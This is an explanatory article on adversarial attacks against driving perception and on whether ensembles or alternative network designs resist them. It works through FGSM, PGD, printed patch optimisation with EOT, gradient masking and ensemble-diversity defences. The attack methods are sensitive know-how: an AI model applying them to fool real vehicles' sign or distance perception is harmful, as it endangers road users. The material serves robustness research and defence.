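# Do ensembles and alternative network designs make driving perception robust to adversarial inputs?

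## What are adversarial inputs to a driving system, and what would inherent robustness mean?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model err, though a person would still read it correctly. In driving, the input is usually a camera image, and the alteration may be a sticker on a stop sign or a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. Neural networks do most of the perception in automated cars, and researchers have known since 2013 that small, well-chosen changes to an image can make a network misclassify it.

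The best-tested remedy is adversarial training, or training the network on adversarial examples. It helps a good deal, but it takes a lot of computation and the protection is far from complete. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make the perception system resistant by design. A designer might use an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models, change the activation function (the nonlinear function that follows each layer of a network), or choose a different architecture.

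### What the car has to perceive

In traffic sign recognition, a detector finds the sign in the image and a classifier identifies it. The task depends on the camera alone, as Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner note in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023), so lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, cannot correct a misread sign. One attack they survey made a classifier label a stop sign as a 45 km/h speed limit, and another caused a 100 km/h sign to be read as 40 km/h. A car that acted on these labels would drive through a junction without stopping or slow sharply on a fast road.

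An object detector outputs a box, a class and a confidence score for each vehicle, pedestrian or sign. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes hiding attacks, which make a real sign undetectable, and appearing attacks, which produce a detection where there is no sign. A hiding attack can cause the car to cross a stop line without stopping, and an appearing attack can make it brake unnecessarily.

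Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel a class, such as road, pavement, lane marking or pedestrian. Mislabelling a patch of pixels can move the perceived edge of the drivable road or erase a lane line. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists lane segmentation among the attacked tasks, along with vehicle detection and lidar perception.

3D detection estimates each object's position, size and heading in metres rather than pixels, so errors can put an object at the wrong distance. Many current systems do this in a bird's-eye view, a grid of the scene from above that can merge data from several sensors. Attacks now target these systems too, most recently in *AdvMTO* (2026). *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler task, estimating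 the distance to the car ahead, in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system on sale to the public. When the lead car was within 20 metres, an optimised pattern over its image shifted the predicted distance by 34.45 metres on average, compared with 0.30 metres for random noise. If the predicted distance is too long, the car brakes too late.

### An attack is an optimisation problem

Write an image as a list *x* of pixel values between 0 and 1, and its true label as *y*. A loss *L* measures how wrong the model's output is. Training lowers the loss by changing the model's weights. An attack keeps the weights fixed and raises the loss by changing the image, within a limit:

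$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

Here *f* is the model, δ is the perturbation, and ε is the limit on its size. Any wrong label counts as success in an untargeted attack, but in a targeted attack the model must output the particular wrong label the attacker chose.

The subscript *p* sets how the perturbation's size is measured. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L∞ limit of 8/255 lets every value change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an L2 limit permits a large change in a few pixels if the rest stay the same. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, with a limit of either 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the L2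 limit, so results under the two limits are not comparable.

The quickest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x), y))$$

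A toy classifier for four-pixel images outputs "stop sign" when the score *w·x* is positive. Its weights are *w* = (2, −1, 3, −2), and the image is *x* = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7). The score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 1.5 − 1.4 = 0.9, which a logistic function converts to a 71% probability of a stop sign. The loss rises as the score falls, so the signs of its gradient are the opposite of the weights' signs, (−1, +1, −1, +1). Multiplying these signs by ε = 0.15 and adding them to the image gives the attacked image, (0.45, 0.55, 0.35, 0.85). Its score is 0.9 − 0.55 + 1.05 − 1.7 = −0.3, a 43% probability, so the classifier no longer outputs "stop sign".

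The score fell by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.15 × 8 = 1.2. That sum grows with the number of pixels, while the change to each pixel stays tiny, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues explain why high-dimensional inputs are so vulnerable. Random noise has no such effect, because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. On a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Under an L2 limit of 0.15, the toy classifier's decision would not change, because the most damaging perturbation, which is parallel to the weight vector, lowers the score by only 0.15 × 4.24 = 0.64.

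Researchers disagree about how far the linear account applies to deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the networks it examined were more nonlinear along the FGSM direction than along random directions, which contradicts the account's basic assumption. FGSM still works on deep networks, but less well than an attack that repeatedly recomputes the gradient.

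That is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It starts at a random point within the limit and repeats a smaller step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y))\right)$$

The step size is α, and Π projects the result back inside the limit whenever a step leaves it. PGD's repeated steps help a lot on deep networks but not on the toy classifier, which is linear and so has the same gradient direction everywhere. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that an attacker using only gradients will rarely do much better than PGD.

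### From faint perturbations to printed patches

To change every pixel that reaches the model, an attacker would have to interfere with the camera's signal, which is conceivable. *AD²* (2026) considers doing this by acoustic or electromagnetic means. In its closed-loop simulation, where the car's own actions determine what its camera records next, perturbing only some of the frames was enough to degrade driving significantly. It is cheaper to print an adversarial patch, a visible pattern confined to one region, such as part of a sign. The patch is limited in area and location, but its colours can be anything, so ε does not apply. Results for faint perturbations are therefore weak evidence about patches, and vice versa.

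A printed patch has to work at many distances and angles and in changing light. Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles this by optimising the average loss over random transformations *t* of the scene (rotation, scaling, brightness and so on):

$$\max_{\text{patch}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[L(f(t(x, \text{patch})),\, y)\right]$$

At each step the attacker samples transformations, averages the gradients across them and updates the patch. Robust physical perturbations (RP2), a method behind many of the stop-sign attacks, also uses photographs of real signs under varied conditions, a mask that keeps the pattern on the sign, and a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

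EOT has another use that matters for any defence with a random element. If a model draws random numbers *r* whenever it runs, a single gradient is unreliable, but the attacker can run it *n* times, with draws *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, and follow the average gradient *g*:

$$g = \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x; r_1),\, y) + \dots + \nabla_x L(f(x; r_n),\, y)}{n}$$

Randomness thus raises the attacker's computing bill without necessarily removing the adversarial examples.

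### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights. If the defence is random, the attacker is usually assumed to know the distribution but not the particular draw, a convention stated in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). A transfer attack needs no access to the target. The attacker computes an adversarial example on a substitute model, and it often fools the target too. In a query-based attack, the attacker submits images to the target and observes its outputs, either confidence scores or only labels. SimBA, for example, changes the image slightly in one random direction at a time and keeps the change if the score of the true class drops.

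An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. Access to the model's weights is not enough to make an attack adaptive. A standard white-box attack uses the weights too, and it may fail on an unusual defence only because it doesn't suit that defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined. The defences came from leading conferences, and the inventors of nearly all of them had already run adaptive evaluations. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques and mostly wrote simpler attacks with better loss functions, but no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences.

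### Gradient masking, and AutoAttack

The most common reason a defence falsely appears to work is gradient masking, in which the defence makes gradients useless to the attacker while adversarial examples remain close by. For example, multiplying all the toy classifier's weights by 1,000 doesn't change its answer on any image, so the same adversarial example still fools it. But the clean image now scores 900, so the gradient of the loss includes a factor of 1/(1 + e⁹⁰⁰), which a computer rounds to zero. FGSM uses the sign of the gradient, so it leaves the image unchanged, and someone who ran only FGSM would wrongly report that the model is perfectly robust.

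Published defences have failed in this way. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a CIFAR-10 model on which PGD was ineffective because nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the model's output scores by a constant made the attack effective. Athalye and colleagues found masking in seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference, and overcame six completely and one in part. They distinguish between gradients that do not exist or are wrong, gradients that depend on randomness, and gradients that vanish or explode in very deep computations. An attacker can use EOT to deal with randomness. For steps that have no usable gradient, the attacker can run the model normally forwards and substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient backwards.

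They also list warning signs: one-step attacks beating iterated ones, attacks without gradients beating white-box attacks, and random sampling finding adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. A larger ε should raise the attack's success rate, and an unlimited ε should bring it to 100%. Plotting the loss around an image is another check. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) shows a loss surface so spiky that plain gradient descent was unlikely to succeed on it.

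Croce and Hein's answer to careless testing was AutoAttack, a fixed suite that leaves nothing for the tester to tune. It has four parts:

- a version of PGD that starts with a step of 2ε and halves it when progress stalls, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm with a loss that divides one difference between class scores by another, so that rescaling the scores changes nothing, aimed at nine target classes in turn;
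- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that works;
- Square Attack, which uses 5,000 queries and no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. When the suite was run on more than 50 published models, it found lower robustness than the original papers reported for all but two, and the gap was over ten percentage points for 13 models. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as still the standard tool. Croce and Hein offered it as a minimal test, not the ultimate attack, since it is not tailored to the specific defense being tested.

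### Reading the numbers

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and limit. The figure is meaningless unless both are given, and it is an upper bound because a better attack can only lower it. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images or frames in which the attack achieves its aim.

Detectors need other measures. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box passes a threshold, often 0.5. This overlap is the intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found. Average precision summarises the two over all confidence thresholds, and mAP is its mean over classes. mAP@50 is mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. For segmentation, mIoU is the IoU computed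 on the pixels of each class and averaged over classes.

These figures can be misleading even when they are accurate. Chen and colleagues attacked a stop-sign detector and measured an mAP@50 of 70.5% under random noise, 72.7% under FGSM and 95.1% under the automatic version of PGD. PGD should be the strongest of these attacks, but it did the least damage. By Athalye and colleagues' criteria, this ordering suggests that the attack failed to optimise, so the result is poor evidence that the detector withstands PGD.

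Fooling the detector in individual frames also does not necessarily make the car behave wrongly. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) fed the results of stop-sign attacks into a full simulated driving system at 25 to 35 mph. The best attack hid the sign from its detector 71.2% of the time, but no attack caused a violation. The attacks were weak at the distances where the car had to begin braking, and by then the tracking software had already registered the sign. When the researchers designed the attack around braking distance and tracking, violations rose by around 70%.

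Attacks may also fail to transfer to commercial cars. The 2019 paper *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported consistent success against one car's sign recognition, but when Wang, Xie and colleagues tested transfer attacks on four commercial vehicle models, 28 of 30 combinations had no effect. The other two worked every time, so the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. They attribute part of the difference to the system remembering a detected sign until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the system could detect it, whereas an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once. If an attack hides the sign with 90% probability at each of ten independent moments, it hides it throughout only 35% of the time.

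### Adversarial training, the yardstick

Adversarial training places the attack inside the training loop. In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, one looks for weights θ that minimise the loss under the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

For each batch of images, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and an ordinary training step then updates the weights on the perturbed images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy under attack depended on what the attacker had access to. A 20-step white-box PGD attack reduced it to 45.8%, flipping a little under half of the images the network would otherwise have got right. Accuracy was 64.2% against examples transferred from a separately trained copy and 86.0% against examples from an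 ordinarily trained copy.

The method has improved a great deal since. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. But adversarial training still tends to lower accuracy on clean images. Bunzel matched 184 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones of the same or a closely related architecture. Under the L∞ limits, the average loss of clean accuracy was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs. A car with a similar loss would perceive its surroundings less accurately on every ordinary drive in exchange for protection against rare attacks.

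Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a normal one. Their best model needed over 10²¹ operations to reach 74% accuracy under attack on images of 32×32 pixels, and they predict that accuracy will level off near 90% however much computation is used. They estimate that people also level off at about 90% on such images, because some perturbations change what the picture shows. Adversarial training also needs large networks. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, small networks trained this way ended up predicting the same class for every image. Training against L∞ perturbations also gives only limited resistance to other kinds.

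### What would count as inherent robustness

Inherent robustness is resistance to attack that comes from a model's design, or from the way several models combine, rather than from training on adversarial examples or filtering the input. Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced FGSM in 2014, argued in the same paper that averaging models does not significantly reduce vulnerability but that more nonlinear kinds of model can, though they are harder to train. A design that worked might avoid both the ninefold increase in training and the loss of accuracy.

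No number of failed attacks can prove that a defence works, because the next one might succeed and refute it. The most persuasive evidence would be robust accuracy that stays well above an ordinary model's under an adaptive white-box attack on the complete system. That attack should cover the rule that combines the models and use EOT to average out any randomness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a 2019 checklist that requires adaptive attacks, varied attacks, and proof that each has converged. There should also be no warning signs of masking.

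The comparison must also be fair. Mądry and colleagues found that enlarging a network, without adversarial training, made it more robust to one-step attacks. An ensemble of five networks should therefore be compared with a single network five times the size, and a new architecture with an old one that has the same training data and clean accuracy. Comparing each with an adversarially trained model under the same attack limit then shows whether the gain is large enough to matter. If an undefended network scores close to zero, an improvement of a few points is real but useless as a defence. For driving, the result must also hold on driving tasks, against patches, and in the car's behaviour.

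A design that only stops attacks from transferring could help protect real cars, because manufacturers do not publish their weights. Wang, Xie and colleagues chose transfer attacks for their tests because they consider them the most realistic threat to a commercial system, and the white-box standard is arguably too severe by comparison. But the protection lasts only until someone extracts the weights or trains a good enough substitute, and the makers of a car on sale for ten years cannot count on either taking that long.

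## Why might several models be harder to fool than one?

An attacker fits a perturbation to a particular network, and a second network with different weights may still give the correct output. If a car averages the outputs of several networks, the attacker has to fool enough of them to change the average. Ensembles also tend to be more accurate than single models on ordinary images, so this defence, unlike adversarial training, need not reduce accuracy on them. Ten networks do, however, need about ten times as much memory and computation as one.

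Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues ran an early test of the idea in *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They had the cameras of self-driving cars in mind, but they experimented on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They averaged the output probabilities of ten networks and tried four ways of making the networks differ: random starting weights, slightly different architectures, a random resample of the training images for each network (bagging), and Gaussian noise added to the training images.

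Many adversarial examples that fooled one CIFAR-10 network did not fool the average of ten. When the networks differed only in their random starting weights, FGSM lowered a single network's accuracy from 79.8% to 17.8%. The same attack, computed on one member, lowered the ensemble's accuracy from 84.5% to 45.4%, which is still a loss of 39 points to an attack that ignored the other nine members. Training with noise gave the best accuracy under this attack, 61.0%, but lowered clean accuracy to 76.9%.

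### Why attacks transfer

Stronger transfer attacks reduce accuracy far more. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) attacked an ordinary ensemble of five CIFAR-10 networks using examples computed on a second ensemble, trained separately on the same data. Ten steps of iterated FGSM reduced the first ensemble's accuracy from 88.9% to 8.6%.

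On the linear account that Goodfellow and colleagues gave, this is unsurprising: networks trained for the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier, so they share their weak directions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the problem to the training data instead. They define a feature as any function *f*(*x*) of the image. For two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

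$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[y\, f(x)] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A faint texture might distinguish lorries from cars quite reliably, yet an attacker could reverse it without visibly changing the picture. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so networks trained on similar images will all use such a feature.

The main experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports this. They perturbed each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled the image with that wrong class. To a person, every label in the new training set looked wrong. A fresh network trained on it still classified 43.7% of normal CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that really do correlate with the classes. Ilyas and colleagues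 then trained five architectures on a set made in this way with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from the set were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. Five is a small sample, but the theory predicted the pattern. The theory doesn't cover every case, and they cite perturbations that another researcher built specifically not to transfer.

Models can share many weaknesses, so a designer cannot simply remove one. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that the examples that transferred between two MNIST networks formed a 25-dimensional space. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) adds that the decision boundaries of two models were, on average, closer to each other than the images were to either boundary, so a perturbation that crosses one boundary will often cross the other. Transfer is not inevitable,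 though, and the 2017 paper also describes a modified MNIST on which examples failed to transfer between a linear and a quadratic model.

Attackers can use ensembles too. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that attacks transfer better to an unknown target when they are computed on more models and more diverse ones.

### What averaging does to a linear attack

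Suppose two linear models each score a two-pixel image, and a positive score means "stop sign". Pixel values are measured from mid-grey, so they can be negative. As with the four-pixel toy classifier, an L∞ attack can lower a score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and an L2 attack by up to ε times the length of the weight vector.

| Weights of the two models | Averaged weights | L2 score loss, one model → average | L∞ score loss, one model → average |
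|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 → 0.71 | 1 → 1 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 1.41 → 1 | 2 → 1 |

The score losses are per unit of ε. In the first pair, each model uses one pixel. An L2 attacker has to split a fixed perturbation budget between the two pixels, so averaging the models helps. An L∞ attacker can change every pixel by the full ε, so it can attack both models at full strength. In the second pair, a brighter second pixel raises one model's stop-sign score and lowers the other's. Averaging cancels the weights on that pixel and halves the L∞ loss.

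Averaging also changes the clean score, so the models should be compared by the smallest ε that changes their decision. For the image (0.4, 0.2), the second pair's scores are 0.6 and 0.2, and L∞ attacks flip them at ε = 0.3 and ε = 0.1. Their average, 0.4, flips only at ε = 0.4, so the ensemble is more robust than either member. The first pair's models flip at ε = 0.4 and ε = 0.2, and their average flips midway between, at ε = 0.3.

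The weight vectors are at right angles in both pairs, so the angle between two models doesn't determine whether averaging them will help against an L∞ attack. The kind of diversity that helps also depends on the attack. If an attacker can cover any one pixel with a patch, averaging the first pair halves the damage, because each pixel affects only one model. Averaging the second pair doesn't reduce the damage, because the attacker can cover the first pixel, on which both models agree. An ensemble meant to resist stickers on signs might therefore need models that rely on different parts of the sign, and those models could still be easily fooled by a faint perturbation of the whole image.

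### When voting helps

The case for voting is usually made with probabilities. If an attack fools each of three models independently with probability 0.3, it fools at least two of them with probability

$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.216$$

With eleven models, the probability of a fooled majority drops to about 0.08. But if the attack fools each model with probability 0.6, it fools a majority of three with probability 0.648 and a majority of eleven with probability 0.75, both worse than using one model. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so it helps only when each model resists the attack more than half the time.

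The assumption that the models fail independently is the weaker one. It could hold roughly if the attack were computed without regard to the other models and the models shared few non-robust features. But an attacker who knows all three models can maximise the sum of their losses, searching all permitted perturbations for one that fools two models together. The chance that a perturbation built for one model also fools another then no longer matters. Even a small image has thousands of values to adjust, which gives the attacker a lot of room to fool two or three models at once.

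### Training models to fail differently

Since ordinary training produces models with similar weaknesses, several groups have added a term to the training loss that rewards differences. Kariyappa and Qureshi's term concerns gradients. Let *g*ₐ be the gradient of member *a*'s loss with respect to the image. The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Kariyappa and Qureshi wanted to reduce the largest cosine among all pairs, but a maximum is awkward to optimise by gradient descent because it depends on only one pair at a time. They used a smooth substitute, the gradient alignment loss (GAL):

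$$\text{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\left(\cos(g_a, g_b)\right)$$

They added half of this to the members' average classification loss. They also had to replace ReLU with leaky ReLU. ReLU outputs zero and passes no gradient for negative inputs, which left so many zeros in the gradients that the penalty had little effect. Leaky ReLU keeps a small slope for those inputs. Clean accuracy fell from 88.9% to 84.0%, but accuracy under the most damaging of five transfer attacks was 50.0%, compared with 8.6% for the ordinary ensemble. They did not test white-box attacks.

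Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Joint Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out how much gradient directions can matter. Suppose that *k* members have gradients of equal length *l* and that every pair meets at the same angle φ. If the scores respond linearly, lowering all of them by an amount *s* takes an L2 perturbation *r* of at least

$$\|r\|_2 \ge \frac{s\sqrt{k}}{l\,\sqrt{(k-1)\cos\varphi + 1}}$$

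With identical gradients, this bound is *s*/*l*, the same as for one model. With gradients at right angles, it is √*k* times larger. For two models that is 1.41 times, the inverse of the 0.71 in the linear example, and for ten models it is still only 3.2 times. The bound becomes infinite when the cosine between each pair of gradients reaches −1/(*k*−1), an angle of 120° for three models, because the gradients then cancel. An infinite bound does not guarantee robustness, because the formula assumes that the scores are linear, and gradient masking can also leave the average with no gradient at the image.

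The formula also assumes that the attacker must fool every member. With averaging, one member whose score changes much faster than the others' can swing the result, so a white-box attacker can concentrate on it. Dabouei and colleagues therefore penalise differences in both direction and size. Here the *g*'s are the gradients of the members' scores for their predicted classes:

$$\lambda_{\text{div}} \cdot \underset{i<j}{\text{mean}}\left(\cos(g_i, g_j) + \tfrac{1}{k-1}\right)^2 + \lambda_{\text{eq}} \cdot \underset{i}{\text{mean}}\left(\|g_i\|_2 - \text{mean length}\right)^2$$

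The first term pushes the angle between every pair of gradients towards the best achievable value. The second makes the gradients equal in length without shrinking them, so it doesn't make any individual member more robust.

Ensemble members with different gradients don't necessarily learn different features. Huang, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Defence by Diversified Simultaneous Training of Deep Ensembles*, penalised the sum of the cosines and found that this alone left the members' high-level features no more distinct than an ordinary ensemble's. They added a form of dropout, which switches off some of a network's units during training, to make each member favour different units.

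Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, target the features directly. Their method picks two training images at random, say a cat *x* and a dog *x*ₛ. It then alters the dog, within a limit, until a hidden layer *l* of member *j* responds to it almost as it does to the cat:

$$x'_j = \arg\min_{z}\; \|f_j^{\,l}(z) - f_j^{\,l}(x)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to } \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

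The result still looks like a dog to a person, but it contains the non-robust features that member *j* associates with this cat. Every other member *i* then learns to label it a dog:

$$\min_{f_i}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j \ne i} L(f_i(x'_j),\, y_s)\right]$$

Here *y*ₛ is the dog's label. The members take turns, so each learns to ignore the features that fool the others. Each can still use non-robust features of its own, which is meant to preserve clean accuracy.

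Yang and colleagues measured how often an example that fooled one member of a three-model ensemble also fooled another. The rate was 3–6% for DVERGE, 60–70% for an earlier method that diversifies the probabilities given to wrong classes, and more than 80% between two of the three members trained with GAL. A majority vote is much harder to fool when these rates are low. If an example that fools one member transfers to each of the other two independently with probability 0.65, it fools a majority 88% of the time, but with probability 0.05 it does so 10% of the time.

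Reducing the angle between gradients has another limitation, which *TRS* (2021) analyses. The gradient describes the loss only close to the image. If it turns quickly, two models whose gradients are at right angles at the image may be vulnerable to the same perturbation a short distance away. Two jagged decision boundaries can even run side by side while being perpendicular almost everywhere. The paper bounds the probability that a targeted L2 attack succeeds on both of two models:

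$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_1 + \xi_2}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on clean data, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model gives the attacker's target label on a clean image. *B* is the largest gradient length, *S* is the largest cosine between the two gradients, and β limits how fast the gradients can change. The bound holds only while the denominator is positive.

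Suppose, for illustration, that the clean losses add up to 0.2, ℓ_min is 3, ε*B* is 1 and βε² is 0.1. The bound is 0.22 with identical gradients and 0.17 with gradients at right angles. If βε² rises to 1, the bound for right angles rises to 0.68, so roughness can easily undo the benefit of gradients that point in different directions. A ReLU network's gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so no finite β exists for it. The bound therefore motivates the training method but does not guarantee anything about the trained network.

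The resulting penalty for each pair of models is

$$\lambda_a\,|\cos(g_1, g_2)| + \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat{x} - x\|_\infty \le \delta}\left(\|g_1(\hat{x})\|_2 + \|g_2(\hat{x})\|_2\right)$$

Because of the absolute value, the cosine penalty is lowest when the models' gradients are at right angles. Without it, the penalty would be lowest when the gradients pointed in opposite directions, and *TRS* warns that this makes the models contradict each other. The second term uses PGD to find the point near the image where the gradients are longest, and shortens them there to smooth the loss indirectly. On CIFAR-10, under 50-step white-box PGD at ε = 0.01, about a third of the usual limit, the cosine penalty alone left 0.0% accuracy. Shortening the gradients only at the image itself raised this to 15.7%, and the full penalty raised it to 50.5%. Shorter gradients also protect a single network, so not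 all of this gain comes from diversity.

DVERGE trains each member on adversarial examples made for the others, and *TRS* runs an attack-like search at every training step, so neither method provides inherent robustness in the strict sense. DVERGE also needs only slightly less computation than adversarial training, and needing much less is one of the main attractions of a defence by design.

### What diversity consists of

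Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*, asked what an ensemble gains from diversity in the first place. They define the gain as the average of the members' worst-case losses minus the worst-case loss of the ensemble. Calculating it exactly is NP-hard even for two ReLU networks, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. So they too assume that outputs respond linearly to small perturbations. For squared loss, the ensemble's worst-case loss is then the members' average worst-case loss minus three terms:

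- **prediction diversity**, the variance of the members' outputs on the clean image;
- **gradient diversity**, ε² times the difference between the members' average squared gradient norm and the squared norm of the averaged gradient;
- **cross diversity**, 2ε times a similar difference in which each gradient norm is multiplied by the size of the output's error on the clean image.

The norm is L1 (the sum of absolute values) for L∞ attacks and L2 for L2 attacks. Under an L∞ attack, the linear pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a gradient diversity of zero, while (1, 1) and (1, −1) has 3ε². But both averaged models lose 1 unit of score per unit of ε. The second pair is more diverse only because its members are twice as vulnerable as the first pair's. Diversity is subtracted from the members' own losses, so it helps only if it grows faster than those losses.

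Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient diversity alone is not enough, and that the average cosine is an incomplete measure even of that. They construct two pairs of models with the same cosine and the same average individual loss, but with ensemble losses of 8 and about 7.2. In their experiments with two CIFAR-10 classes, the ensemble's adversarial loss kept falling as they added networks, up to twelve, while the average cosine hardly changed. For cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers normally use, they derive a similar decomposition with only gradient and cross terms.

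Their own method trains the ensemble members adversarially and rewards them for spreading their mistakes over different wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, adding this reward raised accuracy under AutoAttack's version of PGD only from 50.8% to 52.0%, so nearly all of the robustness came from adversarial training.

### An averaged ensemble is one larger network

An attacker does not have to treat the members as separate obstacles. Averaging is a differentiable operation, so *k* networks and the step that averages their outputs form a single network with *k* branches:

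$$F(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(x), \qquad \nabla_x F(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f_i(x)$$

An attacker can therefore use any white-box attack for a single network on *F*, with about *k* times the computation per step. Vote counts have no useful gradient, but the attacker can optimise the averaged scores instead and then check whether the vote changes.

Strauss and colleagues tried something close to this by averaging the gradients of all ten members' losses. This made one-step FGSM stronger, leaving 33.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 instead of 45.4%. But it made the iterated attack weaker, leaving 68.3% accuracy compared with 52.3% when they computed the attack on one member. An attack that uses every member should do at least as well as one that ignores nine of them, so the weaker result is a sign of poor optimisation. Strauss and colleagues suggest that the members' gradients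 pointed towards different maxima and interfered with each other. The attack took eight steps of 0.0025 with a limit of 0.02, so a pixel could reach the limit only if all eight steps moved it in the same direction.

Yang and colleagues tested DVERGE by attacking the whole ensemble with 50 steps and five random starts. They describe its white-box robustness as "still quite low", which they expected because DVERGE gives the ensemble's members different vulnerabilities without removing them.

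## What happens when an attack is built against the whole ensemble?

Most white-box scores for ensembles come from the ensembles' own designers. When other researchers attacked the same ensembles more carefully, accuracy usually fell sharply, sometimes to zero. These tests used image classification benchmarks, mostly CIFAR-10, and faint perturbations of the whole image. None involved a driving task or an adversarial patch.

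Tramèr and colleagues included three ensembles among the thirteen defences they re-examined in 2020, choosing what appeared to be the strongest of the kind.

### Diversity among the wrong answers

Pang and colleagues had published the first of the three, ADP, in 2019. ADP rewards the members of an ensemble for disagreeing about the wrong classes while they agree on the right one. Its training loss for an image *x* with label *y* is

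$$L(x,y) = \sum_m L_{\text{CE}}(f_m(x), y) - \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(f(x)) - \beta\,\text{Vol}^2\left(\{f_m^{\setminus y}(x)\}\right)$$

The first term is the members' ordinary cross-entropy loss. The second rewards a high entropy 𝓗 in the ensemble's combined output *f*(*x*), which means spreading probability over several classes. The third measures the volume that the members' probability vectors span after the true class is removed from each vector and the remainder is rescaled to length 1.

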